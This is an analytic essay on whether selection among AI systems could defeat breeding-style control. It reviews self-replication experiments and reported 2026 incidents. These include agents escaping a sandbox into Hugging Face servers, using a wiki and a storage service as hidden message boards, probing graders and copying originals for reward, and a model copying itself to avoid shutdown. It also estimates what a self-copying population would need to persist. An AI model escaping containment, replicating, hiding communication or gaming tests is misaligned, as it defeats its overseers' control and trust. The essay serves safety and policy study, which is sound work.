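In a summary for general readers, Boudry grants that domestication has limits. Dogs still bite, and cattle still struggle when people try to slaughter them. A reader of Boudry's later essay is more hopeful. Feral dogs are still tamer than wolves because they descend from animals that people bred, and the reader suggests that an escaped AI system might likewise keep much of its docility.

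Inherited docility would delay the spread of evasive systems, but perhaps not for long. Feral dogs that breed every two years would take almost two centuries to go through the 95 rounds that a variant with a 5 per cent advantage needed to become the majority. Programs that copy themselves every hour would take only four days.

Boudry and Friederich don't extend this reassurance to feral AI. They would expect many generations of unsupervised competition to produce AI systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They illustrate this with "Robotic Park", a scenario imagined by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. In it, an army walls in a huge robot factory and lets the robots fight for control of it, and the winners use the factory to make more of themselves.

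Boudry has since gone further and finds it plausible that someone will eventually release self-reproducing AI into the wild, by accident or out of malice, though he denies that this will happen soon or would end the world. If he is right, it matters how well domestication works in the meantime.

### Objections to the comparison with breeding

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and change them. Müller and colleagues object that the comparison with breeding assumes central control, but users, hobbyists and competitors affect which versions of an open model spread. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

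Boudry answers that breeding has rarely had a central authority. Medieval farmers and dog owners each kept the seeds and puppies they preferred, often without any plan, and together they created today's crops and breeds. He adds that because people select for different traits, AI systems are less likely to converge on a single selfish type.

He is right that a thousand people choosing differs from nobody choosing. His point about diversity is only half right, because variety also makes it easier for a dangerous type to survive somewhere. If each of 1,000 breeders independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of discarding a dangerous variant, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one keeps it. A vicious dog's traits spread to other kennels only if other breeders want its puppies, whereas a program that could copy itself could spread without anyone else choosing it.

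Müller and colleagues also point out that selection continues after release. A company may select for docility, but a platform that uses its model may keep whichever version holds people's attention longest or gets past content filters. The platform's choice can outweigh the company's. Suppose attention-grabbing versions pass the company's tests half as often as docile ones, but the platform makes three times as many copies of each one that passes. They then leave 1.5 times as many copies overall as the docile versions (0.5 × 3).

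Boudry accepts that this could harm society, but says people are still breeding AI for traits they value, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He attributes the harm to the companies' desire for profit, so he sees no point in calling the products selfish. Müller and his co-authors ask "who was controlling whom" when people bred sugar beet for more sucrose, or cannabis for more THC, its main psychoactive ingredient. Boudry replies that one might as well say poodle genes manipulate people through their love of fluffy dogs.

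He is right about sugar beet. It is widely grown because people like sugar, but if they lost that taste, farmers would stop sowing it, and the plant has no way to prevent that. The comparison becomes more worrying when a product makes it harder for people to stop using it, as nicotine does. Someone dependent on a chatbot can still delete it, but that option no longer does much to limit which chatbots spread.

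Boudry's answer is weakest in the case of filters. A spammer who keeps whichever program gets past them is certainly a breeder, but one who breeds for evasion. The spammer controls the program's copying, while everyone else finds the program harder to control. If it ever escaped the spammer's control, it would already have the traits that selection favoured in the earlier removal model.

Another objection is that farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, neither of which helps an animal escape, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability. Müller and colleagues think this closes "the very gap that enables human control". The NESS (2026), the website of a sceptics' society, likewise notes that people have never bred an animal to be more intelligent than themselves.

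Boudry replies that programmers have been making chess computers stronger for decades, and that these now far outplay the best grandmasters but are no harder to control than before. He argues that a desire for dominance doesn't come with intelligence, and that someone has to program it or it has to arise from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess computers show that a machine can gain ability without becoming harder to control. But unlike skill at chess, skill at writing code or finding security flaws helps a system get onto another server. Boudry's reply is also mainly about whether a system would want to escape, while the objection is about whether people could stop it.

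On the second question, Müller and colleagues can cite the experiments mentioned earlier, in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. That ability makes a system harder to contain, whether or not it has any desire to escape. Müller and colleagues also warn that models' capabilities are improving at an alarming rate.

Müller and colleagues overstate the contrast with animals, however. Breeders also selected for controllability when they got rid of animals that attacked them, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research itself says that breeding made domesticated species more controllable. AI developers can do the same, so the outcome depends on whether selection for ability or selection for obedience has the stronger effect on control. If each round of selection for ability lowered some measure of controllability by three points,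 and selection for obedience restored two, control would erode even if every developer selected for obedience.

Finally, Müller and colleagues argue that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour. Boudry replies that dog breeders managed without knowing genetics. Darwin similarly wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Boudry and Friederich add that plant breeders still bombard seeds with radiation and keep whatever turns out well. But they also mention potato varieties that became poisonous, which they attribute to dormant genes becoming active again. The history of breeding therefore includes the kind of hidden failure that worries Müller and colleagues.

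Boudry concedes that judging by behaviour carries risk. The risk is greater for AI than for dogs, because a breeder who misses a rare fault puts one household at risk, while one AI model can handle millions of tasks. Suppose a model fails disastrously in one task out of a million. A test of 10,000 tasks has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing this, but a model that handles ten million tasks a day will fail about ten times a day. To be 95 per cent sure that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need to run about three million tasks without a failure.

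Such failures need not result from selection. Selection spreads them only if their cause also helps a version get copied, for example by making that version more useful. Müller and colleagues think this is likely because they expect useful systems to be harder to control. Boudry doesn't directly address that trade-off in his replies. The remaining objection, that language models already deceive people, raises again the dispute over whether a deployed model has anything at stake.

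### From many breeders to none

A population with many breeders differs from one with none in what happens to unwanted copies. If every copy exists because someone chose to make it and pays to keep it, copies that nobody wants disappear, however many people do the choosing. Without breeders, unwanted copies can persist and multiply. House cats are an intermediate case, because people feed them but most cats choose their own mates.

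AI systems could go from being copied only when people decide to being copied mostly without a human decision, and this could happen without any dramatic escape. For example, for every copy of a bookkeeping agent running at the start of a month, an average of 1.2 might be running at the end. At first, managers decide on every copy. Then they let agents start extra copies during busy periods, within a budget. Later they let agents pay for servers out of the fees they earn, and because the accounts look healthy, they check less and less often. The share of copies made without a manager's decision rises from zero to half, and then to nine tenths.

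The number of copies grows by 20 per cent a month throughout, so counting them would not reveal the change. The change would show if managers stopped approving copies but left the agents' own copying alone. If half the copies existed without approval, each agent would then leave 0.6 copies a month and the lineage would die out. If nine tenths did, each would leave 1.08 and the lineage would keep growing. Above a share of 1/1.2, or about 83 per cent, managers who wanted to end the lineage would have to cut off its money or servers.

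Selection can start to favour a trait that managers dislike well before they lose the ability to end the whole lineage by withholding approval. Suppose a pushier variant makes 20 per cent more copies without approval than the ordinary agent, but irritates managers, who approve 10 per cent fewer. While managers decide on every copy, the variant produces 1.08 copies a month against the ordinary agent's 1.2, so it loses ground. Once half the copies need no approval, it produces 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1.2, or 1.26, and gains ground. It starts to gain when more than a third of copies are made without approval.

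Regulators can therefore measure both the share of copies that people approve and the number of copies a system would leave if people approved none. Rana and Singh want regulators to assess how evolvable a deployment is by examining the model and the whole arrangement around it. In the bookkeeping example, that arrangement includes budgets and payment rules, and it changes while the model stays the same.

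An industry-wide average of how many copies people approve could be misleading. At ten companies of the same size, people might approve nine in ten copies at each, or every copy at nine companies and none at the tenth. The average is 90 per cent in both cases, but only in the second is there a population of AI systems with no human breeder choosing which are copied. O'Connor raises a similar problem about continuity, that a moderately smooth fitness landscape and one that is half flat and half rugged may get the same average score, though populations would evolve differently on each.

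### What firms and buyers select for

As long as people choose which AI systems are copied, the traits that spread depend on their choices. Boudry and Friederich argue that competition needn't make products more dangerous, and give the example of aviation. Airlines compete hard for passengers, who want safe flights, and flying has become much safer. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest sources of energy, although critics had expected competition to erode its safety.

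Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI will be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Reactor inspectors can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, but a general-purpose AI system can cause harm in many ways. Even so, they expect consumers, regulators and courts to keep selecting against selfish systems. Boudry cites Will Rinehart, who argues that the pressure to release new models has led companies to build better alignment tools, and that models now score better on alignment tests, which check whether they behave as people intend.

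Companies also have reason to correct a chatbot that misbehaves in public. Boudry says that if one encourages suicide or entices a journalist to leave a spouse, its maker will quickly update the model to stop the behaviour. This pressure can even lead companies to overcorrect. He adds that Google was widely ridiculed when its efforts to avoid offence led its image generator to produce ethnically diverse Vikings.

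But such pressure acts only on behaviour that people notice. Retraining can select for obedience or for better concealment, depending on what developers change before the next version passes, as in the earlier example of 100 versions with the same flaw. Rinehart's test scores are ambiguous in the same way, because a model can score better by behaving better everywhere or only in tests.

Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the more cautious company, moved the other way in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which had applied whether or not its competitors paused too. A promise to stop if models become dangerous is a stronger check than a promise to stop only if competitors also do. Hendrycks expects competition to weaken checks in this way, although dropping the commitments did not itself select a disobedient model over an obedient one.

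Companies' actions don't show what buyers want. Boudry says that consumers who want safe and accurate AI give companies a reason to provide it, but he also mentions users who complain that some chatbots have become so cautious that they are boring. Airline passengers share the danger when an airline neglects safety, but when people use AI to write advertisements or sift job applications, the harm can often fall on others. Buyers may also care more that an AI obeys them than that it obeys its developer. A chatbot that agrees with everything its user says is very obedient to that user.

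If courts made developers pay for the harm their systems did to other people, developers would have a reason to select against harmful systems even when their customers didn't mind the harm.

Release decisions, lawsuits and customers mainly affect the models that companies sell. But a company can also run many copies of a model internally without ever selling it. If those copies help build the model's successors, the traits that managers tolerate in them may influence the next generation more than customers' preferences do.

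## How far present AI systems meet the conditions

The copies of a model that a company runs internally still have a breeder, as long as someone there decides which ones to start. Experiments and incident reports from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how close AI systems have come to reproducing without one. Rana and Singh listed five properties that regulators should check when they assess how evolvable a deployment is:

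- *Copying*: the system can make or start copies of itself on its own.
- *Lasting heritable changes*: changes to parts of the system, such as its prompts or code, persist and can pass to later copies.
- *Variation*: something produces new variants, such as rewriting, further training, merging or self-modification.
- *Selection pressure*: rewards, test scores, users' attention, sales, survival or evasion make some variants more successful than others.
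- *Access*: the system can reach browsers, command lines, cloud computers, robots or the workings of an institution.

The first four conditions are roughly Lewontin's, with copying made explicit. Selection can occur without the fifth, as it did in Tierra, but a population with no access to the outside world ends when someone turns off the machine.

### Copying

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 systems, each made up of a language model and a program that let the model type commands. They told each system to replicate itself onto a second device that it had access to, without telling it how. A trial succeeded if a separate copy of the model and its program was running at the end and answering requests. Eleven systems succeeded in at least one trial, the smallest with 14 billion parameters.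 Some of the other 21 may also have been capable of it, because each system had only ten trials, and a system that succeeds one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of failing all ten.

In the study's main test, the systems copied themselves because the researchers told them to. In one additional scenario, a system working on an unrelated task came across signs that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself. Müller and colleagues cite this study when they write that AI systems have replicated "without explicit prompting", which is true only of the second scenario.

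The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the separate skills that self-replication would require, using a set of tasks called RepliBench. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these tasks, and that two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. The models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and compute, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. Scores on separate steps make replication look easier than it is, because a model must complete every step. If there were five independent steps and a model managed each 60 per cent of the time, it would complete all five only 8 per cent of the time. The institute thought models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had not seen any try to replicate without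 being prompted.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. They told agents to break into a second machine, install a model there and start it running. The agents had the target's address, and the researchers had given the target one easy weakness and no defences.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs in which it refused | Working copies in the other runs |
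|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |

Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, had managed 6 per cent. Companies have released stronger models since, so these figures probably understate what the best systems can now do.

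However, the 81 per cent figure does not measure reproduction in the evolutionary sense. Opus 4.6 runs on its maker's servers and could not copy its own weights, so it installed Qwen's. The copy did not inherit the skill that had produced it. If Opus were better at this task, it would make more copies of Qwen but still none of itself.

The Qwen models did reproduce. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19 per cent at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third, though the targets also differed.

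If such copying took hold outside a laboratory, selection might favour models that refuse less often. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 per cent of its runs against the first target. A variant that never refused, and succeeded at the same rate when it attempted the task, would make about 2.6 times as many copies. Such a variant would not have to arise by chance, because anyone can remove refusals from an open model by training it further.

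### Changes that last

The copies in these experiments had the same weights as their parents, and in the chain from Canada to India each copy also received the original prompt. A lineage like this can spread, but selection can't change it. The agents installed their copies in different ways, but each agent worked out how to do so itself, so these differences were not inherited in any obvious way.

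The Darwin Gödel Machine, the earlier example of breeding, has the inheritance and variation that these copies lacked. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began with a single coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. They kept the agent's language model fixed and let the surrounding code vary, including its tools and its way of working through a problem.

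The system ran for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. When choosing parents, the program favoured agents with high scores and few offspring. Each parent examined the records of its test, proposed a feature to add, and rewrote its own code to include it. The program discarded agents that could no longer edit code and kept all the others, so a mediocre agent might become a parent later. In one run, the line leading to the best agent twice passed through versions that scored worse than their parents.

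The share of SWE-bench tasks that the best agent solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent, and on Polyglot it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new features included finer control over file editing and making several attempts and choosing the best. Gains tapered off quickly in a comparison run in which the original agent made all the changes, so improvements were never used to make further improvements.

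Zhang and colleagues then ran both the first agent and the best one with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best solved 59.5 per cent. The improvements were therefore in the agent's code, and they still worked with a model other than the one used while the code evolved.

The researchers also fixed the rule for picking parents, which supports Boudry's view of the system as breeding. Some later systems move more of the process into software. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that evaluates an agent by the performance of all its descendants, much like the lineage exponent in Harris's model. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A system that can do this may still have to pass a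 test that people chose.

Rana and Singh's main example of why regulators should hurry is Continual Harness, which Karten and colleagues described in 2026. A harness is everything around a model that turns it into an agent, such as its prompt, tools and memory. Continual Harness lets an agent revise its prompt, memory, skills and helper agents while it works, without restarting. *Adaptive Auto-Harness* (2026) describes the method as alternating between action and refinement. The revisions can also be combined with updates to the model's weights.

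*Prime Agent* (2026) uses this method in an agent whose notes normally belong to one session. The agent can ask to keep some notes for all later sessions. The software records the trigger and purpose of each change, and can restore an earlier version. An agent that improves its own notes is learning rather than reproducing. The notes become heritable once other sessions or copies start from them, and selection can act on them only if different versions compete. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) comes closer to selection. Its system proposes new versions of the harness, and an automatic evaluator accepts a version only if it does better on current work and can still do what worked before.

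All this evidence comes from laboratories, but agents have also passed on text outside them, in a cruder way. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming, as a private message board. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), investigators found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Posts on a public site can outlast the agents that wrote them, so other agents can act on them later. Because the investigators rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, someone could check whether later posts repeated certain instructions more than others. If they did, and the wording of those instructions was the reason, this would be selection among pieces of text, even though the agents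 left no offspring.

### Pressure to get round restrictions

Every AI system that people test, buy or abandon is under some selection pressure, but the worry in this debate is pressure that rewards evasion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives evidence of such pressure in the training of IM1, an internal research model.

During one of the training runs that contributed to IM1, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, examined the code that graded them and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original, submitted the copy and received a high reward. Agents that were meant to work alone also communicated more as training went on. OpenAI believes this began as a habit carried over from other tasks, where it had trained models to work in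 teams.

This pressure acted by adjusting one set of weights during training, not by making some copies outnumber others. It could lead to selection at the next stage if a company kept the best-scoring of several versions.

Discovery had the opposite effect on IM1. In updates to its first notice about the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. IM1 had got round more restrictions than its developers thought possible, but these measures ended its chance of being copied, as Boudry would expect.

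### Access, and the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during tests of how well several OpenAI models could exploit security flaws, the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had relaxed some of the usual safeguards for these tests but had not given the models a direct internet connection.

The agents had also found a way to leave messages for one another in a service OpenAI used to store software. The first message dates from 12 May. In early July OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the service after an outage, which erased the messages, though the people handling the outage didn't know how important they were. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. Erasing the messages had removed what agents inherited through text, but not their tendency to write messages, which presumably came from their training.

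The agents were looking for answers to their test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the intrusion. Many agents already had the answer they needed but had wrongly concluded that the grader would also check how they had found it. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login details and some private data. OpenAI does not mention any copying of the model's weights in its account of the events.

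Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruders had tampered with public models or datasets. Such tampering would matter for evolution because other developers download those models and build on them. An agent that altered a popular model could have left thousands of descendants, copied by users rather than by the agent itself.

Other incidents also show agents going beyond what people allowed. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, includes 24 from public sources, most of them probably from real use, and leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic's reports on its own models supplied 21 of these and an OpenAI post supplied the other three, so the collection depends heavily on what two companies chose to publish. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose the wiki episode,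 and has promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Incident counts may therefore rise because companies disclose more, even if agents behave no worse.

People grant AI systems most of their access, so no break-in is needed. The UK AI Security Institute classified more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces increasingly let the systems carry out transactions as well as read data. The institute relied on the publishers' descriptions of the tools and did not check whether those descriptions were accurate.

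### From an escape to a lineage

A system that escapes but leaves no copies has a fitness of zero. OpenAI had started the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and it began stopping their test runs on 19 July. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the agents left no descendants outside its control. A thousand exact copies would have been a serious outbreak, but not natural selection, which requires variation among the copies.

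To show that selection had begun, investigators would need to know which copy came from which, and to find an inherited trait that some copies had and others lacked. They would also need to show that copies with the trait left more offspring than those without it in similar conditions, and that luck did not explain the difference.

Luck is hard to rule out in a small outbreak. Suppose investigators trace 80 copies, half of which delete their activity records. The 40 that delete them make 52 new copies in a week, and the other 40 make 36. If copies arise independently and deleting records makes no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. With 400 copies of each kind and the same rates of copying, chance would almost never produce such a difference. Even then, the copies that delete their records might have started on better machines. Investigators would need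 to compare copies on similar machines, or see the same pattern in several separate outbreaks.

Hintze has produced a complete record of this kind, using 100 tiny language models in a sealed environment. Each model could write a program that, when run, trained a new model to write the same program. Mistakes in writing the program were the mutations. Every model had the same compute budget, so one that used less compute to copy itself could leave more offspring, and one that copied itself more accurately left more working offspring.

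The founding model copied itself exactly only about 5.5 per cent of the time. After 16 generations the average was 92 per cent, and Hintze traced the improvement to two mutations. The founder produced 2 exact copies among 24 offspring, the first model with one mutation produced 12 among 21, and the first with both produced 21 among 25. All 88 working models in the last generation descended from the founder through the same two mutations. This is selection, but it acted on how well the models copied themselves and had nothing to do with evading human control.

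In another experiment, Hintze let models copy their weights directly, with small random changes. At the highest mutation rate most populations died out, because errors that broke the copying program built up faster than selection removed them. Twelve populations survived by losing the ability to mutate. A model that copies itself perfectly has no broken offspring, so it can take over, and evolution then stops. Hintze suggests that evolution in self-copying models may limit itself in this way. This limit would be less reassuring about agents that copy their weights exactly but keep changing their prompts and memories, because selection could still act on the prompts and memories.

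Exact copying would also make an outbreak harder to investigate. Biologists can reconstruct descent from the harmless mutations that build up in DNA, as they did for the malaria parasites in Ethiopia. Identical files contain no such marks, so investigators would have to rely on records of when and where each copy started. Rana and Singh propose records of descent that would cover tools, reward models, settings, prompts and memories. These would at least show which authorised version an escaped copy came from.

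### Barriers to a lasting population

A population of AI systems that ran independently of people would first need hardware. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B on a single A100, a processor designed for AI work, at a rental price of 1 to 2 dollars an hour. The larger Qwen model needed two newer processors costing 5 to 8 dollars an hour, and its files took up about 119 gigabytes. Each copy of the smaller model would have to earn 24 to 48 dollars a day to cover its rent, and a thousand copies would cost about 9 to 18 million dollars a year. A copy that earned only its own rent could keep running but could not pay for a second copy. It would also need customers, a way of receiving money and a cloud company willing to accept it. RepliBench tests some of these skills in simplified form, but passing such tests is much easier than running a business for months.

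A copy could avoid the rent by taking over other people's machines. The number of new copies it leaves is roughly the number of suitable machines it finds per day, times its chance of success on each, times the number of days before someone removes it. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At the smaller Qwen model's success rate of 33 per cent, a copy that lasted ten days would replace itself if it found one suitable machine about every three days. At a success rate of 6 per cent, it would have to find about 1.7 a day. If owners removed intruders after one day, it would need about 3 a day at the 33 per cent rate and 17 a day at the 6 per cent rate.

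Those success rates come from targets without defences, so an agent copying itself in the real world would need to find more machines than the rates suggest. Air and colleagues did not test whether agents could find suitable machines. They think finding them is probably the main obstacle, since few servers on the internet have the right processors, whereas ordinary malware can run on almost any computer. This is becoming easier because capable models are getting smaller and more machines have suitable processors. The two smaller Qwen models that succeeded can already run on the best consumer graphics cards.

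Owners respond at widely varying speeds. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and began containing it within days. OpenAI's agents first gained unintended access to the internet on 26 May, but the company uncovered the full extent of their activity only after a security alert on 19 July, nearly eight weeks later. An internal team had seen some of the activity in late May, but the people who dealt with the outage in July did not learn of its significance. Since a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, a delay of weeks would leave time for many generations.

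The need to obtain weights is a strong barrier to independence for the most capable models, which are closed, but not for open ones. An agent based on a closed model can act on distant machines, but the model runs on the company's servers, so the company can stop it. To become independent, the agent would have to steal its own weights and find enough hardware to run them. Open models are free to download, and in a few of Air and colleagues' runs, agents fetched the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from their own machine. Deleting every unauthorised copy of such a model would still leave the public download, from which new copies could be made.

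A lasting population would also need variation, which takes a lot of computing time to produce by training. Hintze tried to copy a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by training a new model on its output. After about two days on a powerful rented processor, the new model beat random guessing on standard tests by only about a third as much as its parent did. A better copy would have taken 10 to 16 days, and a hundred of them about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. The smallest model that wrote a self-replicating program in Hintze's tests was 45 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B. Models small enough to reproduce practically by this kind of training therefore can't yet design their own reproduction.

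Changing a prompt or a memory takes almost no resources by comparison. An independent population would therefore most likely consist of exact copies of an open model, with notes that each copy could edit and pass on. These parts have been demonstrated separately. Air and colleagues had models that copied themselves, and *Prime Agent* describes notes that persist and change. Combining them would take engineering rather than a scientific discovery. The population would still need enough machines to replace the copies that people removed, and no experiment or incident so far has shown that it could find them.

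### Thresholds for release

Rana and Singh propose requirements that a powerful agent should meet before developers release it. It must not acquire cloud computers by itself or deploy itself without supervision, and it must run inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can reach. Each variant must carry a signature that the developer can revoke. An independent system must log risky actions, and the agent must pass shutdown tests that are fixed in advance and held in unfamiliar conditions.

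The ban on acquiring cloud computers makes sense because it limits copying whatever the agent's motives are. It would do little about a stolen or open model that someone else had already set loose. The sandbox requirement needs a test of whether the sandbox works, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet even though the company had isolated them. Logs help only if someone reads them and can act on them, as the eight-week delay at OpenAI showed.

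Although Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, most of their conditions are rules that a system either meets or breaks. Regulators could add numerical limits, for instance on the share of copies that start without human approval. None of the conditions directly limits selection pressure. An agent could satisfy all of them while its managers unintentionally gave more compute to the versions that avoided oversight. Developers who kept the proposed records of descent could check for this by comparing how many copies each variant left, and could change how they allocate compute before the evasive versions became common.
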